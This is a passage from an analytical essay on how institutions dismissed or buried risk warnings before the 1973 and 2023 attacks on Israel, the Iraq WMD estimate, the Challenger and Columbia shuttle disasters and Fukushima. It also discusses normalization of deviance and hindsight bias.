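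Far more senior people had no more success. Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded the signals intelligence unit, noticed that the Egyptian activity had spread beyond the area of the exercise. According to testimony reported by Cohen (2014), he told Zeira that he accepted the research department's view but wanted to call up 100 to 150 reservists in case it was mistaken. The reservists would have improved the listening coverage and helped establish whether the Egyptian activity was an exercise. Zeira refused, saying that intelligence had to "protect the nerves of the country". By 5 October, five of the directorate's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals who relied on the directorate's estimate did not know this.

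The directorate also had evidence against the concept. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part* counts 23 unequivocal warnings between mid-July and 6 October from the best sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. It adds that Egypt's reported aims had shrunk over time. Crossing the canal and holding a strip of land takes much less air power than advancing far into Sinai, so the concept's first premise had become much weaker. As its title shows, the account takes the Mossad's side in a long quarrel with the directorate. On the eve of war, a source put the chance of an attack on 6 October at "99 percent", according to a document in the Israel State Archives.

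Zeira had some reason to be confident that there would be no attack. President Sadat of Egypt had called 1971 "the Year of Decision" and then done nothing, and repeated threats like this made him look like he was crying wolf, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*. Zeira had also doubted an alarm in the spring of 1973 and been right. American analysts also judged that there would be no attack, as Penney recounts in *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. They had no reputation to protect in Israel, although they may have been influenced by Israeli confidence. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* that Israel's leaders felt safe with a low estimate of the risk of war because they were certain they would get at least 48 hours' warning.

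Zeira seems to have believed his forecast, which distinguishes this case from the count in Saigon. But he refused to test it by calling up a hundred-odd reservists, which would have cost Israel almost nothing compared with a general mobilization. A sincere forecaster with a 1% doubt should have wanted to know the result.

### Israel, 2023: a plan that looked too ambitious

Fifty years and one day after that attack, Hamas invaded southern Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli officials had held a Hamas plan for such an invasion for more than a year. The plan, about 40 pages long and code-named Jericho Wall by the Israeli army, described how to overwhelm the fortifications around Gaza, take over Israeli cities and storm military bases, but it set no date. Officers thought it was beyond Hamas's ability, according to The New York Times' *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than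 a year ago*. In one earlier assessment, however, quoted by The Independent, the military said it could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan.

In July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely followed its attack plan. The trainees had used the same Quran quotation that appeared at the top of the plan. The analyst warned that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out. The colonel who received the report called the scenario "totally imaginative" and wrote, "in short, let's wait patiently". The analyst answered, "I utterly refute that the scenario is imaginary". Colleagues backed the warning, and one reminded the others of the 1973 war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel had detailed Hamas attack plans a year ago, dismissed them*.

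The colonel read the report and gave a reason for doubting it. But "wait patiently" makes sense only if some expected event will settle the question before it matters. Nobody appears to have said what further sign would change the assessment, or by when. The analyst's warning didn't include a date or a probability either, but it was right about the enemy's capability. That should have been enough to change how many troops guarded the border, since an army prepares for what an enemy can do as well as for what it probably intends.

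The army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, blamed officers' long-held belief that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. A separate investigation is now examining Jericho Wall. Its head, the reserve general Roni Numa, said in July 2026 that Israel had failed to understand plans "placed at our doorstep" for nearly a decade. The 2023 reports had dated the first of those plans much later. *October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) also quotes Numa as shocked that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) sees the same habits, including groupthink and contempt for the enemy, in both 1973 and 2023, even though Israel had spent decades studying the first failure. Israel also set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973, but it did not prevent the failure in 2023.

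So far the army has mostly investigated itself. Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister during the attack, long opposed a state commission with broad powers. On 25 November 2026 a bill to create one passed a preliminary vote by 65 to 50, with three more readings to come (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026). By 4 December Netanyahu was offering a state inquiry during coalition talks (i24NEWS, *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry*, 2026). Until a commission reports, the public record contains much more about what officers believed than about what ministers knew or wanted to hear.

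### Iraq, 2002: a dissent on the record

The director of central intelligence has the final say on the findings of American national intelligence estimates. But an agency that fails to persuade the others may write a dissent into the text, as the Senate Intelligence Committee explained in its 2004 report on Iraq. Some agencies dissented in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, and they were right about the most alarming part of it.

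Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. At the start of the Bush administration, the agencies had agreed that it was not. Their view began to change after they learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of very hard aluminum from Hong Kong, according to a later New York Times investigation. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were probably for ordinary artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy specialists about the tubes, and also said the evidence did not make a compelling case that the program had restarted. The Senate committee later agreed with both departments about the tubes and with the State Department about the program.

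The dissents had little effect. The Energy Department had weakened its own dissent by accepting that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program by other means. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* describes how administration officials cited the tubes in public and played down the disagreement, and how some later intelligence reports left out the State Department's separate doubts about a supposed uranium purchase in Niger. The Arms Control Association also reports that Carl Ford, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, told a presidential commission that he and senior officials had discussed before the invasion the possibility that Iraq had not restarted its program. But no rule required anyone who relied on the estimate to answer the dissent.

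The dissent might not have changed the decision to go to war. Neither dissenting department disputed the finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong, and the administration could have argued for war on that basis alone. The estimate also came late. Senators asked for it in September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks, though such estimates typically take three to six months.

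### Did politics change the Iraq estimate?

Two official inquiries looked for politicization, which means bending intelligence to suit a policy. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts (Conclusion 83 of its report). In 2005, a presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, also found none. In its letter to President Bush, the commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments. It blamed poor information, bad analysis and a failure to make clear how much those judgments rested on assumptions. It added that the analysts had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2005).

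There is good reason to think the analysts' error was sincere. Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, so its denials were weak evidence. CIA analysts had also concluded in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, well before the administration began to argue publicly for war. Pressure in 2002 could not have caused that belief, though it could have made them more confident in it.

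Critics replied that the inquiries were too narrow. Media Matters (2006) pointed out that the commission said it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that Republicans on the Senate committee stressed that no analyst had reported being pressured, while Democrats saw ample evidence of intimidation. Analysts who shade a judgment to please superiors may not notice doing so, and those who do notice have good reason not to tell a senator.

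Paul Pillar, who was the national intelligence officer for the Middle East in the run-up to the Iraq war, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He wrote that analysts could tell which conclusions were welcome, and that drafts supporting the policy passed through review more easily than drafts that did not. He also wrote that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment on Iraq until a year into the war. The October 2002 estimate is consistent with this, since it was senators who requested it.

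The political scientist Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) tries to explain when leaders politicize intelligence. Rovner argues that they can usually ignore estimates they dislike, but once they have publicly committed to a disputed policy, they need the agencies to appear to agree, and open disagreement becomes dangerous. He applies this argument to the 1967 count and to Iraq. It explains why Westmoreland's command could not let the CIA publish a different number.

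The evidence of pressure on analysts is weaker for Iraq than for Vietnam. Historians have Abrams's cable and Hawkins's admission about the ceiling in Saigon, but nobody has produced a similar order to conclude that Iraq was building a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said that the change in the estimates during 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

Suppression can also happen without political pressure. The commission's report describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball, a defector whose claims about biological weapons the agency had relied on. Carnegie Endowment (2005) treated this as evidence against the finding on political pressure. But CIA managers had vouched for the claims, so they had their own reason to resent the doubts and could have acted without pressure from the White House.

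### What the owners believed

The people responsible for these official estimates would not all have reacted to better evidence in the same way. In Saigon it would have been useless, because Hawkins and Graham already believed the higher figure. They defended the lower one because publishing the higher one would have embarrassed the command. Only someone outside the command could have published the higher figure, and Helms, who had the power to do so, chose not to.

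In Israel, better evidence might have changed the responsible officers' minds in both 1973 and 2023 if they had looked for it. They appear to have believed their theories, and each new sign had a possible innocent explanation, such as that an exercise was routine or an ambitious plan was only aspirational. Fear of losing face may also have played a part, since it is embarrassing for an intelligence chief to tell the general staff that war is very unlikely and then change his mind the next day. Nobody can tell from a transcript how much that fear mattered.

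Unlike Siman-Tov, the Iraq dissenters in the State and Energy departments had a guaranteed place in the document that went to the country's leaders. The document preserved their estimate intact under their departments' names, and later inquiries could check it. But officials could still cite the majority's view without explaining why the dissenters were wrong.

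## What happened to engineers' risk estimates before disasters?

The dissenters on Iraq got their doubts into the document that the country's leaders received. Most of the engineers' warnings about two space shuttles and a nuclear power plant stopped with managers, who argued them down, failed to pass them on or sent them away for study. Investigators and courts later examined the charts, e-mails and testimony, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what the managers knew.

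### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. The estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

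The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them: Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

| Over 135 flights | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 1.35 | 0.00135 |
| Chance of no loss | 26% | 99.87% |
| Chance of at least one loss | 74% | About 1 in 740 |
| Chance of two or more losses | 39% | About 1 in 1.1 million |

The shuttle's record of two losses in 135 flights is about 260,000 times as probable at the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 as at the managers' estimate. This comparison slightly favors the engineers, because Feynman interviewed them after Challenger, when a risk of 1 in 100 was easy to believe. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights after Challenger, one of which ended in disaster. That result is still over 300 times as probable at 1 in 100, though NASA had redesigned the part that failed on Challenger. The full record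 is too short to distinguish between closer estimates, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, which make two losses about equally probable.

The engineers also disagreed with one another about how likely the shuttle's main engines alone were to fail. An independent engineer who advised NASA estimated the chance at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. The Rocketdyne engineers were much more confident than the Marshall engineers, which resembles the Google employees' excessive optimism about their own projects.

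Feynman preferred estimates that started from past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the rockets Ullian counted had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or should be.

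He suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding. Or they may have believed their figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their engineers.

### Challenger: the night before the launch

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, warned about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later concluded that the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster had failed.

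On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, the engineers learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

That evening Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers at the launch site and at Marshall, which oversaw the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, hot gas had blown soot past the first of the two rings in a joint.

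The limit marked the edge of the engineers' experience, not a temperature at which they had calculated that the seals would fail. NASA officials pointed out that soot had also escaped on a flight launched at 75°F, which weakened the engineers' case. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later told the Presidential Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive" but pointed in the wrong direction.

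George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He acknowledged that he might have said something like "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" According to the commission's chronology, Thiokol had earlier suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. But Mulloy had a point, because the rule would also have applied to every later flight in cold weather.

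Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents made the decision themselves, without polling the engineers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called this a "final management review", though people often describe it as a vote. When the teleconference resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

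The managers at Thiokol changed their recommendation without learning much new about the seals. Lund attributed the change to a shift in the burden of proof. Normally, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. If engineers put the chance of a seal failing in the cold at 10%, for example, they cannot prove that it will fail, and managers cannot prove that it will hold. The shuttle then stays on the ground if the managers have to prove safety, but flies if the engineers have to prove danger.

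Managers at Marshall also did not pass the warning on. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that he had decided not to refer it to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program. Later that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the warning. Mulloy told the commission that his level of management was responsible for the O-ring issue and had resolved it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit. Challenger took off the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

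The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. Boisjoly believed the managers were under great pressure, but said management had every right to hear an engineer and then decide otherwise. The decision would have been closer to a reasoned rejection if NASA's top managers had known that the engineers still disagreed.

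### Columbia: three requests for pictures

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had recorded what it did to the wing. The military could photograph the shuttle in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three requests for such pictures.

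| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | The head of the photo analysis group | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale contacted the Defense Department on January 22 |
| January 21 | A contractor's manager, for staff who were assessing the damage | Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager | Austin telephoned the Defense Department |
| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the damage assessment team | His own engineering managers | They told him the next day that the shuttle program was not asking for pictures |

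On January 22 Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, that he and Hale had approached the military. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None said they did, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the damage assessment team, although it was analyzing the strike.

She worried that turning the shuttle to expose the wing would interrupt the crew's experiments. According to notes the board obtained, she also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough to help, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

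Ham said afterward that she never learned who wanted the pictures. By her account, she spent much of January 22 trying to find out (New York Times, 2003). There is some support for this, since the engineers had sent their request through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, and according to Spaceflight Now, nobody raised the requests at her team's meetings. But the board found that managers had asked who wanted the pictures when they should have asked whether the pictures were needed.

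The engineers took the cancellation of their request for pictures as a refusal, and learned that they would need a "mandatory" reason to reverse it. When investigators asked them what that meant, most of them shrugged. They wanted the pictures to assess the damage, but first had to show that it was serious enough to justify taking them. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

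The engineers never forecast that Columbia would be lost. They estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which its developers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-resistant tiles, but the team discounted this because the program usually exaggerated the damage from small pieces. They concluded that the strike did not endanger the crew but stressed how uncertain they were. By January 26 Rocha had accepted that conclusion too.

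Much of the uncertainty did not reach Ham's team, which heard a spoken summary on January 24 without the engineers' charts. The summary mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but nobody asked about the method, and the minutes left out the debris strike. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

A manager who sincerely thought Columbia's wing was sound could still have asked for pictures of it, just as Zeira could have called up a hundred reservists in 1973. The only strong reason not to ask was the belief that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle. Nobody tested that belief until after the accident, when NASA studied the question and concluded that it might have rescued the crew by launching another shuttle, Atlantis, although the attempt would have been difficult.

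### Fukushima: the 15.7-meter wave

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had prepared its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, for a tsunami of about 6 meters. In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, a deep fault zone offshore. No such earthquake was on record off Fukushima.

In 2008 TEPCO's civil engineering unit had specialists calculate what this would mean for the plant. They took an earthquake that had struck farther north in 1896, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and modeled the resulting wave. At its highest, the water reached 15.7 meters. The ground around the four oldest reactors was only 10 meters above sea level. (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) credits a similar figure to the government's assessment, but the 15.7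 meters came from TEPCO's own calculation.)

The unit presented the 15.7-meter figure to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, in June 2008. On July 31 he decided not to start building defenses against such a wave, and to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers whether the assumed earthquake was realistic. The society had written the method that Japanese utilities used to estimate tsunamis. TEPCO did not give the figure to the nuclear regulator until March 7, 2011. Four days later, with the society's study still unfinished, a tsunami flooded the site, reaching about 15 meters above sea level in places. The water knocked out the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

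The unit forecast roughly the right flood height, but partly for the wrong reasons, because the earthquake it modeled was very different from the real one. The modeled earthquake had a magnitude of about 8.2. The real one had a magnitude of 9.0, released more than ten times as much energy, and broke a stretch of fault about twice as long and several times as wide. The modeled wave rose highest at the southern end of the site, while the real one also poured over the eastern side, directly in front of the reactors.

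The wave's direction affects whether a different decision in 2008 would have saved the plant. If TEPCO had built a sea wall only where the model predicted flooding, the 2011 wave might still have come in from the east. Japan's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in June 2022, when it found that the state did not have to compensate people who had fled the area. Other precautions depended less on the wave's direction. Shareholders who sued the executives argued that TEPCO could have put an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025).

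The 15.7-meter estimate also didn't include a probability. It was the height the tsunami would reach if a particular earthquake struck. The government body had put the chance of such an earthquake on any given stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 per year. On that estimate, the chance of one during the 31 months between Muto's decision and the disaster was about half a percent. That is a high risk for a nuclear plant with no defense against the wave, though it would be low for a business project.

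The society's study could have changed the estimate, because specialists disagreed about the government's warning. But the reactors were already running and an earthquake could come at any moment, so nobody could be sure the study would finish in time. TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions while it waited, such as making the rooms that held the power equipment watertight.

### What the courts decided

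Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted.

| Date | Court | Type of case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal | Acquitted three former executives of negligence |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholder lawsuit | Ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal | Upheld the acquittals |
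| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal | Made the acquittals final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholder lawsuit | Reversed the 13 trillion yen award |

Muto was a defendant in both cases. (One of the three men acquitted in 2019, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died before the Supreme Court ruled.)

The 2022 award was 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion). Forty-eight shareholders had brought the suit (Fortune, 2022). The judge, Yoshihide Asakura, found that the executives had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. The money would have gone to TEPCO itself because the shareholders were suing on the company's behalf (Newsday, 2025).

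The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* described the acquittals as at odds with the award in the shareholder lawsuit. The two did not strictly contradict each other, since a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil judgment. But the High Court's 2025 ruling in the same lawsuit does conflict with the award. The executives argued that the risk was unpredictable and that the studies behind the warning were not credible. The court found that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, even though the government's assessment was six years old when the unit made its calculation.

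The disagreement was over how good a warning has to be before executives must act on it. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. It is also hard to judge whether an accident was foreseeable once everyone knows what happened. The final answer on liability would not settle whether TEPCO suppressed the estimate, because executives can set a forecast aside for a bad reason even when the law does not oblige them to act on it.

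### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster does not depend on anyone having suppressed anything. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* came out on the disaster's tenth anniversary, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but found that they had mostly followed the rules. She called what went wrong the normalization of deviance.

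The risk that engineers accept can grow gradually. A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers study the problem, conclude that it is tolerable within certain limits, and record it as an acceptable risk. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgment. When a somewhat worse fault appears, they compare it with the fault they have already accepted, not with the original design. Each decision looks reasonable to the people making it, and nobody decides to accept the whole increase in risk.

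The O-rings followed this pattern. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode them at all. When one ring eroded by a third of its radius, officials noted that a ring in a test had failed only when the cut was three times as deep, and claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor because the beam should not have cracked at all. In July 1985 NASA restricted launches because a seal had failed completely on an earlier flight. Mulloy had the authority to waive the restriction, and did so for six flights in a row.

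NASA originally required that the fuel tank not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found seven flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank.

| Flight | Foam lost | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the shuttle and closed the matter |
| January 1990 | Part of a 28-inch patch | Made small holes in the foam to release trapped gas |
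| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was not a safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Asked for a report, later due after two more flights |
| January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Judged that it would mean repairs after landing |

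NASA had formally classified every earlier foam loss it noticed as an anomaly, which someone had to resolve before the next flight. The loss in October 2002 was the first it noticed but did not classify this way.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is almost 100%. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. Similarly, if one in ten losses of foam from that part of the tank would destroy a shuttle, the chance of getting through the first six unharmed would still be 53%.

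The drift was not inevitable even at NASA, since Feynman found no sign of it in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program the way a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting back those tests because the software had such a good record.

### Which explanation fits the three cases?

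If Vaughan is right, engineers as well as managers would have come to accept the fault, and managers would have had little to hide. If managers were instead protecting their own judgment, they would have demanded stronger evidence for warnings that contradicted it, and kept those warnings from people who could overrule them.

Much of the Challenger story fits Vaughan's account. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying the joint at ordinary temperatures, despite the erosion. The commission thought neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's booster managers had considered the erosion critical. Hardy asked Thiokol to put its final recommendation in writing, which someone trying to hide a dispute would be unlikely to do.

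But the engineers objected that night because it was colder than any conditions they had accepted before. Past flights could explain why managers were comfortable with erosion, but not why Marshall suddenly wanted proof of danger instead of proof of safety. Some of the people who rejected the warning had also committed themselves earlier. Mulloy had waived the launch restrictions, and Joseph Kilminster, one of Thiokol's four managers, had certified on January 9 that the boosters were ready to fly. The most suspicious fact is the telephone call to Aldrich, the program's manager, who was told about parachutes but not about the two-hour argument over whether the boosters would hold. Mulloy's explanation was that the argument was over, and he may have been sincere, but the commission saw a wider habit at Marshall of containing serious problems instead of reporting them.

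Thiokol's managers had another motive, to keep their customer satisfied. They acted more like Prendergast's yes-men than like an owner defending a forecast, because they gave up their own official position and adopted Marshall's.

Columbia fits Vaughan's account better. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought so highly of her work that it invited her to testify at a hearing on how organizations deal with risky enterprises. After two decades of foam damage, managers had come to treat it as a repair job. The engineers shared this view enough to explain away their own program's alarming result, and Mission Control told the crew about the strike without expressing concern. No evidence suggests that Ham privately thought the wing was badly damaged.

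Ham did have a schedule to protect, however, because she was also helping to manage the next launch. NASA would have had to delay that flight if it had treated the foam as a serious problem, and it was under heavy pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. On January 21 Ham wrote to her superior that the case for flying after the October foam loss "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the meeting where NASA accepted that case. Yet the board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next launch, not Columbia. Her team also met only five times in 16 days, although the rules required daily meetings.

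Vaughan's account explains Fukushima least well, because the plant had no series of worsening floods that its managers learned to accept. Decades without a large tsunami may have made them complacent, but the 15.7-meter estimate was more than twice the height they had planned for, and Muto treated it as a new question. He also had a substantial reason to doubt it. But accepting the figure would have meant expensive construction and awkward questions about whether the reactors should keep running in the meantime. The delay in telling the regulator looks more like an owner protecting a judgment from questions the regulator could have asked in 2008.

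## How much of the pattern is hindsight?

Commissions studied the warnings about Challenger, Columbia and Fukushima because all three ended in disaster, and nobody convenes a commission on a project that went well despite a warning. Most large projects probably have someone who expects trouble, and usually the trouble never comes. An investigator who reads the files after a failure will therefore often find a warning, and the managers who overrode it may just have been unlucky.

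Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, made this objection about near misses, events that could have ended in an accident but did not. He observed (2014) that experts look for near misses after every serious accident and almost always find some, but nobody catalogs near misses that no accident followed. If a tank explodes, investigators should ask whether it had more near misses than the tanks that did not explode. The blog Mistake Bank (2011) quotes three researchers who found near misses before every disaster they studied. The researchers could have found the same thing if near misses were common everywhere.

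### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), asked why the United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack on its Pacific fleet in December 1941. American officials had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target. But according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, they also had intelligence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made them less vigilant, and they found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

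Wohlstetter called the evidence that mattered "signals" and the mass of conflicting evidence around it "noise". Different agencies held different signals, and secrecy rules and ordinary bureaucracy kept anyone at the center from putting them together. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, so readers who know about the attack can pick out the signals easily.

Noise can explain why a warning was missed even if no one suppressed or rejected it. It is a good explanation for 1941 and a fair one for Israel in 1973, where repeated threats had come to nothing. It does not explain Challenger, because Thiokol's engineers warned the managers who were deciding whether to launch, and no other signals were competing for those managers' attention.

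### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people who know how something turned out can still judge how likely it looked beforehand. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which of four outcomes had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

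| Outcome of the Gurkha campaign | Average estimate by students told nothing | Average estimate by students told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, the reported outcome seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points (range 3.6 to 23.4). The odds roughly doubled. With that shift, an investigator who would have estimated a 20% chance of failure beforehand would estimate about 33% afterward.

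The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact much more important than did students who thought the Gurkhas had won.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who had not known the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. Inquiries have to make the same kind of guess when they decide what a manager should have seen.

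People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. An engineer could therefore sincerely remember giving a firmer warning than the one in the files. For the same reason, General Abrams's cable of August 1967 is better evidence about the count in Saigon than what officers told a court in the 1980s.

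FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a substantial average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and their estimate across all comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure may come from the same data, since the summaries of the two failures share a sentence almost word for word. Hindsight bias is probably real, because it has appeared in many other kinds of study, but its size seems to vary too much to correct an inquiry's findings by a fixed amount.

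Revising a risk estimate after the event is also sometimes legitimate. After Challenger, engineers had good reason to think the seals were more dangerous in the cold than they had thought. Investigators make a mistake only if they assume the danger was equally clear the night before the launch.

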